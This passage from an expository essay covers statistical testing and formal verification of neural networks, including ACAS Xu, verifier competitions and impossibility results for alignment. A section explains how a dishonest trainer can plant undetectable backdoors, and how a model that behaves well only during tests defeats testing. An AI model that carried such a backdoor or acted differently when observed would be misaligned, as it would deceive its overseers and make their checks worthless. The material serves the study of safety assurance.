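Test results can reduce this doubt. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a new release's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable belief consistent with this puts 90 per cent on exactly a tenth and 10 per cent on a rate just above the human one. Each mile without a death is slightly more likely under the lower rate. After 76 million such miles, Bayes' rule raises the confidence that the release is no worse than human drivers to 95 per cent, compared with the 275 million miles needed when testing is the only evidence. If the engineers were only 50 per cent sure at the start, they would need 300 million miles, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the testing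 needed. For an aircraft system with a target of one failure in a billion hours, a similar 90 per cent belief would still leave 830 million hours of failure-free testing.

The starting figure needs evidence as well. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, someone with no prior view who has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten good releases in a row would justify a starting figure of about 92 per cent. But this calculation assumes that all ten met the target, which the developers may not have been able to establish, and that the new release is of the same kind.

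### Dividing up the operating conditions

Another reply is to stop treating all miles, or all prompts, as alike. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates the problem using a network that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures measures 94 per cent accuracy, while a tester with 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the network would get 90.7 per cent right. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the separate results for cats and dogs by how common each animal is.

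Wiesbrock proposes doing the same for complicated settings such as automatic trains. Engineers list the conditions a train may meet, including weather, signals and road crossings, and estimate how often each combination occurs. They keep dividing the conditions into smaller groups until they can reasonably assume that the system performs about equally well within each one. They then draw test cases from each group in proportion to how often it occurs.

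Dividing the evidence also shows where there is too little of it. Suppose a car drives 10 million miles without a serious error, and 10,000 of those miles pass through road works. The overall limit is three errors in 10 million miles, but the limit for road works is much weaker, at three in 10,000. Testers can then look for more road works instead of adding ordinary miles. The approach depends on someone having thought of each category and estimated its frequency, because a situation missing from the list is neither tested nor counted in the result.

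### Two guarantees from machine learning

Machine learning has its own guarantees based on distributions that don't require anyone to understand a network's weights. A generalisation bound puts an upper limit on how often a trained system will be wrong on new cases, given how it did on its training examples. The developer can't apply the rule of three to those examples, because training selected the network for doing well on them. The bound has to allow for every network that training could have selected.

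Let *H* be the number of possible networks. One particular network with error rate *r* gets all *n* training examples right with probability at most *e*⁻ʳⁿ. The chance that any network with an error rate of *r* or more does so is therefore at most *H* times that. Setting this equal to α gives, with confidence 1 − α, for every network that makes no training errors,

error rate < (ln *H* + ln(1/α))/*n*

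If *H* is 1, ln *H* is zero and the formula reduces to the failure-free rule. For a tiny network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, *H* is 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ and ln *H* is about 11,090. With a million training examples and 95 per cent confidence, the error rate is then at most about 1.1 per cent. For a network with a million weights, the limit is about 1,100 per cent, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Researchers have found tighter bounds, for example by using the fact that many trained networks can be heavily compressed. These bounds still limit only the average error rate, and the limits are far above one error in a billion.

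Conformal prediction takes a different approach: it attaches a range of answers to each prediction and limits how often the true answer falls outside the range. The developer sets aside *n* cases that played no part in training, measures the error on each, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. Let *q* be the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The range *C*(*X*) for a new case *X* contains every answer within *q* of the prediction, and the true answer *Y* satisfies

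P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the charity's agent estimates how many minutes each letter will take to answer. Staff record the actual time for 19 letters and want 90 per cent coverage, so they set *q* to the 18th smallest error, 12 minutes. When the agent estimates 30 minutes for the next letter, the range is 18 to 42. This works because the new letter's error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of those places it is no larger than *q*. The guarantee would hold even if the agent estimated very poorly, though the ranges would be wide.

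However, the 90 per cent is an average over all letters. If one letter in 20 is a legal complaint, the range could be wrong for every complaint without breaking the guarantee. Very low miss rates also require many set-aside cases, about a billion for a rate of one in a billion. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and only a range containing every possible answer keeps the guarantee.

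Both guarantees assume that new cases statistically resemble the old ones. The generalisation bound requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, meaning that the set-aside cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Distribution shift breaks both assumptions, and a model that acts differently when tested would also undermine the guarantees. If the charity knows that complaints have doubled, it can reweight its old letters to match. It can't do that for a fraudster who keeps rewriting a letter until the agent gets it wrong, because the fraudster decides which letters arrive.

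## Can a trained network be proved to stay within limits?

Engineers can now prove that some networks with millions of weights stay within limits, though mostly for narrow properties and small sets of inputs. To do so, they have to reason about the network's arithmetic instead of observing its results. If a guarantee holds for every possible letter, a fraudster cannot get round it by rewriting one.

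### The verification problem

Let *f* be the function that a network computes, *X* a set of inputs and *P* a property of outputs. The engineers want to know whether

*f*(*x*) satisfies *P* for every *x* in *X*

Programs called verifiers try to settle this. In practice, they search for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* whose output breaks *P* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If a verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input and see the failure.

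*X* is often a box, meaning each input has its own lower and upper limit. The verifier has to cover every point in the box at once.

### From intervals to exact answers

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of the methods for proving that a trained network stays within limits. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the low end of the range for each input with a positive weight and the high end for each input with a negative weight. The opposite ends give the highest possible value.

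Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, so both results lie between −2 and 2. The next layer computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. Adding the two ranges gives *z* a range of −4 to 4, but *z* equals 2*x*₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. The computed range is too wide because the method treats *y*₁ and *y*₂ as independent. They can't both be 2, since *y*₁ reaches 2 only if *x*₂ is 1 and *y*₂ reaches 2 only if *x*₂ is −1.

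Interval bounds are sound, since the true range always lies inside the calculated one, but they may be too loose to be useful. In the example, a verifier could not prove that *z* stays below 3, although it does. The looseness also builds up from layer to layer. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a calculation between two graphics processors, they had to use intervals for some intermediate steps. This made no real difference to the bounds for a two-layer network, but it shifted them by up to 5.6 for four layers and by nearly 800 for six.

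A tighter method, CROWN, tracks how each quantity depends on the original inputs. It works backwards from *z*, replacing *y*₁ and *y*₂ with their formulas, so *x*₂ cancels out and the range is exact.

ReLUs complicate this, because a ReLU is not a linear function. Suppose a ReLU receives a sum *s* that lies between *l* and *u*. If *l* is at least zero, the ReLU passes *s* on unchanged, and if *u* is at most zero, it always outputs zero. Otherwise CROWN encloses it between two straight lines:

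*λs* ≤ ReLU(*s*) ≤ *u*(*s* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The slope *λ* can be any number from 0 to 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts it for each neuron to get the tightest result. For a sum between −2 and 2, the upper line is *s*/2 + 1, which is exact at both ends but too high by 1 in the middle.

Now change the example to *z* = ReLU(*y*₁) + ReLU(*y*₂). The true maximum is still 2, while intervals give 4. CROWN gives

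*z* ≤ (*y*₁/2 + 1) + (*y*₂/2 + 1) = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3

If the engineers need to prove that *z* never exceeds 2.5, this bound is not good enough, and a verifier that used only CROWN would have to answer "unknown". Branch-and-bound gets further by splitting the problem into cases:

- If *y*₁ is negative, the first ReLU outputs zero. Then *z* is ReLU(*y*₂), which is at most 2.
- If *y*₁ is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs *y*₁. The bound is then *y*₁ + *y*₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits this case again.
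  - If *y*₂ is negative, *z* is *y*₁, which is at most 2.
  - If *y*₂ is zero or more, *z* is *y*₁ + *y*₂ = 2*x*₁, which is at most 2.

Because the cases cover every possible input, proving the property in each case proves it for the whole network. Once the verifier has split every neuron, the network is a linear function in each case, and the verifier can calculate the answer exactly. The method is therefore complete, meaning that it always settles the question given enough time. The number of cases can double with every neuron, so this can take impractically long. In practice, good bounds often settle most cases before every neuron has been split.

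### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks totalling less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of these networks.

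Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. The network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

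Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts from trial values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five attempts at repair. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set figure | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
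| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
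| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |
| Three other checks for consistent advice | 1 each | Proved |

The 35 violations in the second row were a problem with the property rather than the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the engineers decided this was acceptable. The violation near the bottom of the table was a real fault. Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the engineers planned to remove it by retraining.

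The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total, and one of the single-network checks took 50 hours. Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the organisers set 186 questions about the same networks and allowed 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered them all, proving 139 properties and showing that the other 47 were violated.

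### Robustness around one input

Properties could be written for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities. Correctness is hard to specify for pictures, so engineers usually check local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an input *x*₀, within a distance *δ*, if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from *x*₀ by at most *δ* in each number.

Katz and colleagues tested this at five points in one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but found a change of at most 0.05 that did. At three others, even changes of up to 0.1 could not alter it. Proofs covering larger changes took longer. At one point, the time rose from six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 to four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

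A certificate of local robustness covers only one input and its immediate surroundings, and it doesn't establish that the network's answer is correct. Katz and colleagues also defined a global version, which covers all inputs at once by comparing two copies of the network, but they could prove it only for small networks.

Developers can report the share of test pictures that a network both classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses networks trained specifically to make such proofs possible. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for three of them, where a permitted change of 2/255 means two steps on the usual 255-step scale for each colour:

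| Pictures | Permitted change | Correct on the original picture | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. A developer who wants proof that barely noticeable changes to a picture won't change the network's answer has to accept many more mistakes on unaltered pictures. For most uses, the proof doesn't justify the extra mistakes unless somebody is likely to attack the system with such changes.

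### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness certificate without analysing the network's weights. It turns the network into a new classifier, which adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.

Suppose the network answers "dog" on a proportion *p* of noisy copies. If someone alters the picture, the cloud of noisy copies moves, but it still overlaps with the old cloud. Let *d* be the size of the alteration, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. However the network behaves, the new proportion of "dog" answers is at least

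Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*)

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Dog" remains the most common answer while this figure is above one half, which means while

*d* < *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from *p* and *σ* alone. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so this radius allows all of them to change by about 5/255, or a few to change by much more.

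The developer has to estimate *p* by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all give "dog", the developer can use the rule of three to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is above 0.9997, which gives a radius of 1.72. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 2.0. Because *p* is estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a correct proof from a verifier.

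Smoothing only requires running the network, so it works on networks too large for a verifier. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so anyone who relies on it has to run the network many times for each decision and accept that noise makes the answers less accurate.

### How far verifiers have got

The annual competition between verifiers gives the clearest picture of what they can prove. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 questions. The tool α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. It combines CROWN with branch-and-bound and examines thousands of cases in parallel on a graphics processor. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94 per cent, by proving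 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Its results varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Questions | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
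| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, though some allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder. Their developers had already reduced the number of layers to make verification more feasible.

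The 94 per cent also depends on the choice of questions. Developers proposed the benchmarks, and the competing teams voted on which ones to count. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries CROWN without splitting, settled 46 per cent of the questions. However, several benchmarks leave out easy questions to make the competition harder.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties, though Ladner and colleagues count missing counterexamples as well as wrong answers. An early version of Agate received 955 of the 1,135 penalties, and its developer reports a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, and the tools in second and third place had none.

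### Rounding

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two processors that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different outputs from identical weights.

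The verifier's calculations are also subject to rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have made the verifier Reluplex at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used rounded numbers and checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. They acknowledged that these checks increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

The competition organisers ran into the problem when deciding which answers were correct. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a question's rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another submitted an acceptable counterexample to it. In 2026 they required the input to obey the limits exactly, then ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output missed the failure condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but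 the counterexample didn't count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues note that the fixed software also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case still depends on the computer.

A verifier can allow for rounding by always rounding its lower limits down and its upper limits up. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics processor. Engineers can also leave a margin, for example by proving that an output stays below 2.4 when the real limit is 2.5. Rounding errors are usually tiny, so they mainly matter when a proof shows that an output is only just within its limit.

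### Bugs in the verifier

A mistake in the verifier can be much worse, because it can produce a false proof. If branch-and-bound accidentally drops one case, the verifier will never search that case for counterexamples, and the proof it reports will look like any other. The error may go unnoticed for years, whereas a false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks are designed to catch such mistakes. SAT ReLU consists of 100 networks built from logic puzzles with known answers, and α,β-CROWN got them all right. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples planted where the usual search methods would miss them, and the winner received its only penalty on that benchmark.

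Elsewhere, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, although it came tenth overall and α,β-CROWN reported only 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the competition would be unlikely to expose a mistake, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples.

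One remedy is to verify the verification tool itself. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of a tool called VERAPAK that divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes. For example, dividing a 10-by-8 rectangle into four along each side should produce 16 pieces that fill the rectangle without overlapping. They wrote a model of this procedure in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the pieces always fill the original box without overlapping and that the procedure always finishes. The statements needed for the proof increased the code from about 100 lines of program logic to 400 lines.

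The proof applies to a model that uses exact numbers, but VERAPAK runs in Python with rounded ones. Davis and colleagues therefore tested the real program on 100,000 randomly altered boxes and found no violation beyond a small allowance for rounding. By the rule of three, this supports a failure rate below about three in 100,000 for boxes generated in the same way. Davis and colleagues also assume that the separate programs that analyse each small box are correct.

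Another remedy is for the verifier to record each step of its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For the earlier example with two ReLUs, the record would list the cases and the bound for each, and the checker would only have to confirm that the cases cover every possible input and that the arithmetic is right. Davis and colleagues cite one such checker, which Desmartin and others built in 2025 for the verifier Marabou and which has itself been proved correct. The competition organisers hope eventually to require such records from every tool.

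A checked record would matter even more for verifiers that no person has read closely. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote most of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, over two months. Vibecheck received no penalties, which is impressive, but a checked record would be a better reason to rely on it for aircraft.

### What a proof covers in use

For the collision-avoidance networks, a proof covers every input within stated ranges, while simulation tests only a sample. An earlier approach to approving the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them had gone well, they would have supported a limit of about two failures per million encounters like those in the simulation. A proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead covers every combination of distance, angle and speed within the stated ranges, including combinations that no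 simulation has produced.

Aircraft can still collide even if the network gives the specified advice. The sensors might report the wrong distance, the aircraft might turn too slowly, or a sequence of individually reasonable pieces of advice might lead into danger. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions, which requires a model of how both aircraft move. Prebet and colleagues started from a model of motion in their work on cars, so they could connect a network's outputs to crashes.

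For networks that process images, the range of inputs covered by a proof can be extremely small. One benchmark tests whether slight camera movements could change the output of image classifiers for indoor robots. The verifier α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 cases, but the movements are only around a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark adds a second network that generates pictures of a runway from an aircraft's position and heading. The verifier can then cover a whole range of positions, but the proof applies to the generated pictures and not to what a real camera would show.

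The sentence benchmark most resembles the charity's agent. Its small networks decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier then checked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly. It proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. Some of those counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside its box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The charity could use such a network to filter incoming letters, but it would have no proof about what the agent writes in reply.

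A proof, like a test record, no longer applies once engineers retrain the network, so they have to prove everything again. For ACAS Xu this used to take days. Under the competition's time limits, all 186 checks now take at most six hours. This makes a small network with good specifications far easier to re-approve after a change than a fleet of cars that has to build up its mileage again.

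## Why do proofs fail to reach large, general-purpose models?

Verifiers can prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, but the 2026 competition included no large language model. Faster computers alone would not close the gap, because checking a network can take an impractical amount of computation, nobody has a complete formal definition of "harmful" to check against, and a network can contain behaviour that no efficient test would reveal. Several recent papers argue that proofs of safety are impossible even in principle. Many of their theorems are correct, but they usually concern all possible systems, whereas a hospital or a charity wants a guarantee about the one it uses.

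### A logic puzzle inside a network

Branch-and-bound can double its number of cases with every neuron. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved that searching for a counterexample is NP-complete, which is a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid such growth on every network. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into any one of them.

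The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network. Each clue in the puzzle lists three statements, at least one of which must be true, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The solver has to make each letter true or false so that every clue holds. In a simplified version of the encoding, the network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, and 1 stands for true. For the clue above, it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*)))

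If every letter is 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the clue holds and 0 when it doesn't. Inputs of one half would also give 1 without solving the puzzle, so the network computes a penalty for each letter, *a* − ReLU(2*a* − 1), which is zero only if *a* is exactly 0 or 1. The output is the sum of the clue values minus the sum of the penalties. With 50 clues, it reaches 50 only on an input that solves the puzzle. Proving that the output stays below 50 therefore requires proving that the puzzle has no solution.

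A verifier that was quick on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, along with every other problem in NP. Whether any method can do this is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, in which case every complete verifier is slow on some networks. If one does exist, quick verifiers are possible in principle.

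The result concerns the hardest networks, so engineers can learn little from it about the particular network they are working on. Each ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) cases, yet the best verifier settled every competition question about these networks and the ones built from logic puzzles.

### Text of any length

Verification is decidable for ReLU networks, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right answer eventually. Bollig shows this by writing each neuron as a statement that either its sum is at most zero and its output is zero, or its sum is positive and its output equals the sum. A known algorithm can decide any formula built from such statements. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can be harder to verify because theoretical models of them allow text of any length.

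Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, asked whether an algorithm can decide if there is any text that a given transformer accepts. Many safety checks have this form. To check that a transformer accepts only files in which a value follows every key, for example, a verifier looks for an accepted file in which a value is missing. They studied encoders, which read a text and return a verdict. The answer depends on how far the mathematics idealises the transformer:

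| Length of text | Precision of the arithmetic | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | No |
| Unlimited | Grows slowly with the length of the text | No |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in some settings |
| Limited | Any | Yes, but the problem is at least NP-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proposed solution may take exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no quick method exists for NEXPTIME-hard problems, whatever the answer to P versus NP.

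Real models use a fixed number of bits and have a maximum text length, so the undecidable cases don't apply to them. However, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts, which is far too many to check one by one.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves a related result for transformers with fixed precision. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all, or whether two of them always agree, is EXPSPACE-complete, so the hardest cases need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The second question would matter to a developer who compresses a model and wants proof that its behaviour hasn't changed. Transformers are hard to check because a small one can describe a very complicated set of texts. The smallest equivalent finite automaton, a simple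 machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states, can be doubly exponentially larger. For a size of 10, a doubly exponential number such as 2¹⁰²⁴ has 309 digits.

These results also concern worst cases. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability theorem doesn't rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes answer "unknown". Such answers are already common for the competition's small vision transformers, and a language model with 70 billion weights is about a million times larger.

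### Rice's theorem and agents

Many arguments that AI safety is unprovable rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains undecidability with a program that contradicts its own checker. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever disclose a donor's details. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints a donor's address if the result is "safe", and prints nothing if the result is "unsafe". The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist.

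Rice's theorem still allows a checker that is right about many programs and answers "unknown" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply to a single fixed network with bounded inputs and outputs. Such a network always finishes its calculation, so engineers could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs of *L* bits and apply the oracle to each output. This takes 65,536 runs for 16-bit inputs, but for the charity's prompts of up to 20 tokens, the number is finite but far too large to test.

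The theorem can apply again when a model is part of an agent. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, describes a program that calls a language model repeatedly until the model produces a stop signal. Suppose the charity's agent can also save notes to a disk of unlimited size, and write and run its own programs. Each call to the model finishes, but the agent as a whole can carry out any computation. No algorithm can then decide for every such agent whether it will ever stop, or whether it will ever leak.

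The problem remains decidable because real disks are finite, but a million bits of memory have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, far too many to check. A step counter that forces the agent to stop is more useful. If the agent must stop after 50 steps and each step reads a limited amount of text, a verifier only has to check runs of at most 50 steps, though there may still be far too many of them.

### What should the proof say?

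Even a verifier that could check any network instantly would still need a specification. Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a function that returns true or false for every output, and acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty in practice.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives several reasons why nobody can write a complete definition of acceptable behaviour. People disagree about values, their instructions and choices reveal only part of what they want, and norms change over time, partly because of AI. The consequences of a response can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. In one example, an AI system helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The help looks harmless, but if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, the same information could be dangerous. The response is identical in both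 cases, so no oracle that examines only the response can tell them apart.

Harm can also come from several responses combined. The charity's agent might tell one correspondent that a surgeon has retired to the village and another that a retired surgeon paid for the roof. A specification that covers one response at a time could allow both, even though together they identify the donor.

Any proof about harm is a proof about a stand-in for it, such as a list of forbidden phrases or a second network trained to recognise harmful text. If engineers proved that the second network never flags the model's output, they would have ruled out everything that network classifies as harmful, but the model could still produce harmful text that the network misclassifies as safe.

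But a proof can be valuable without covering every kind of harm. The train controller's proof shows only that the train stops in time, which is worth knowing. The charity could specify that the agent must never attach the donor file to an outgoing message, and a machine could check that exactly. Großmann accepts that such narrow goals are achievable under restricted conditions. It is a mistake, however, to present a proof of a narrow property as proof that the agent is harmless.

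### Backdoors that no test can find

Even if the specification is right, a network may break it only on inputs that nobody would think to try. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a network and can trigger with a special input. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs can detect. Someone who can run both the original and the backdoored network can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, but the person who planted the backdoor can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering almost any input.

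A stronger result has been proved for certain simple kinds of network. Even a person with all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell an altered network from an unaltered one. Both results rest on cryptographic assumptions, so they hold as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time.

The stronger result also limits verifiers. If a quick, sound verifier could certify even a modest share of honestly trained networks as free of such backdoors, anyone could use it to tell honest networks from altered ones, because it would never certify an altered one. The theorem rules this out, so a quick, sound verifier must return "unknown" almost every time for these networks.

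The theorem shows that someone can plant such a backdoor, not that ordinary training produces one. This result matters most to a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier. The buyer may be able to use randomised smoothing to block a backdoor without detecting it. The smoothing certificate holds however the underlying network behaves, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer.

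Similar reasoning applies to a model that behaves well only during tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a hypothesis about a model as verifiable only if no other hypothesis would produce the same test data. A model that is always safe and one that is safe only during tests would produce identical data, so these tests can't establish which one the charity has. This result follows almost directly from the definition and applies only to a given set of tests, so new tests or a study of the weights might tell the two models apart.

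### Do the impossibility proofs hold?

Several papers present limits like these as proof that it is impossible to guarantee alignment, meaning that an AI system does what people intend. Proving that no method works for every system does not prove that no method works for a particular system, and whether the papers' conclusions follow often depends on this difference.

In an early argument of this kind, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) showed that no algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently general program, whether it will harm people. This result leaves open whether engineers can prove a particular program harmless, or limit what it can do without predicting its behaviour.

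Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable. They assume a universal system, meaning one that can carry out any computation, and rely on the undecidability of whether programs halt and on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Under these assumptions, some questions about such systems have no general answer, but others are easy to answer. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot send an email, however general its reasoning. The paper's experiments don't test the claim, because they measured how readily chatbots changed their opinions in ten ethical debates with 1,029 comments.

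*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that engineers can in principle check one fixed, finite system. It argues that an AI system able to rewrite itself needs a wider guarantee, because it might turn into any of infinitely many others. The paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every possible self-modification, whether it preserves safety. This part is correct, because it is Rice's theorem applied to changes in programs.

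Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have lasting certification only if it has stopped changing its behaviour. But designers could require a sound verifier to prove each update safe before they install it. This would reject some good updates, but every version they ran would be proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita treats such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, so the claim that lasting certification is impossible for changing systems depends partly on what counts as general.

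Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once. Half of the argument covers ReLU networks as a class and assumes that P and NP differ; this half is correct and restates the NP-completeness result. Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem does not apply to deployed language models, because they have limited context and precision.

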